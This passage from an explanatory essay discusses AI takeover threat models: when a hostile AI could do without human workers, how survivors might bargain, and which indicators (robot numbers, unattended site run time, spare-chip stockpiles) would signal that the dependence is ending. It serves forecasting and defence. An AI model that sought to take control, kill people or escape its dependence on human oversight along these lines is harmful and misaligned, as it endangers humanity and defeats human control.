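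An AI's dependence on human workers might not protect most people's lives. Fifty million workers would be about 0.6% of the world's population. They would need food, medicine and spare parts from many other people, so an AI couldn't kill everyone else and expect production to continue. But as robots took over farming and transport, it would have less reason to keep those other people alive.

If an AI still needed human workers after a first attack, the survivors could bargain by threatening to strike or sabotage its machines. They would have to know who they were working for and be able to organise, even though the AI might control their communications. Cotra worries about the point at which an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because it could then rely on a small number of defectors or prisoners.

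An AI might also not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, though Lee thinks that might take decades. If Cotra is right, a low robot count could be falsely reassuring.

### The same robots could fit the filters

Installing defences would take far fewer robots than replacing humanity. If a million robots each fitted one classroom-sized room a day, they could finish the roughly 128 million such rooms in American commercial buildings in a little over four months, given enough equipment and permission to enter. Buterin adds that a robot economy could make such equipment locally, without global supply chains. But local production would also end an AI's dependence on those supply chains.

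Installation might be harder early in the boom. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the price of physical goods at first. A school district would have to compete with robot factories for electricians. Governments could avoid some of that competition by ordering filters and lamps before the boom, or by reserving some of the first capable robots for public buildings. Reserving robots works only while they obey people, which is the problem Kokotajlo raised about all defences that AI builds.

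### Would anyone notice the dependence ending?

Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, people still do odd tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. She wants researchers to map the whole system that produces and powers AI, and to track how many people could disappear without affecting it. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots factories make, what they cost and how easily owners can repair them. He expects companies to use cheaper specialised machines for 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, so he would see a surge in humanoids as a sign that robots were starting to do the rest too.

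| Measure | Recent figure | Sign that dependence may be ending |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to sustain today's AI | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | A fall to thousands |
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million, up 9% in a year | Doubling every year or two |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 factory employees | 152 worldwide, according to IFR | Thousands, including in mines and power stations |
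| Humanoid shipments | Over 38,000 in nine months | Millions a year, mostly for production and repair |

A more direct test would be to measure how long a power station, mine or chip factory can run with nobody on site. If that time rose from days to months, the workers would be losing leverage over the AI that uses what those sites produce. Unusually large stocks of spare chips and transformers would be another warning sign, because they could keep an AI running during the years before it could make its own.

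All these measures track when an AI could kill everyone and still keep itself running, which may be long after it has taken control, as in *AI 2027*.
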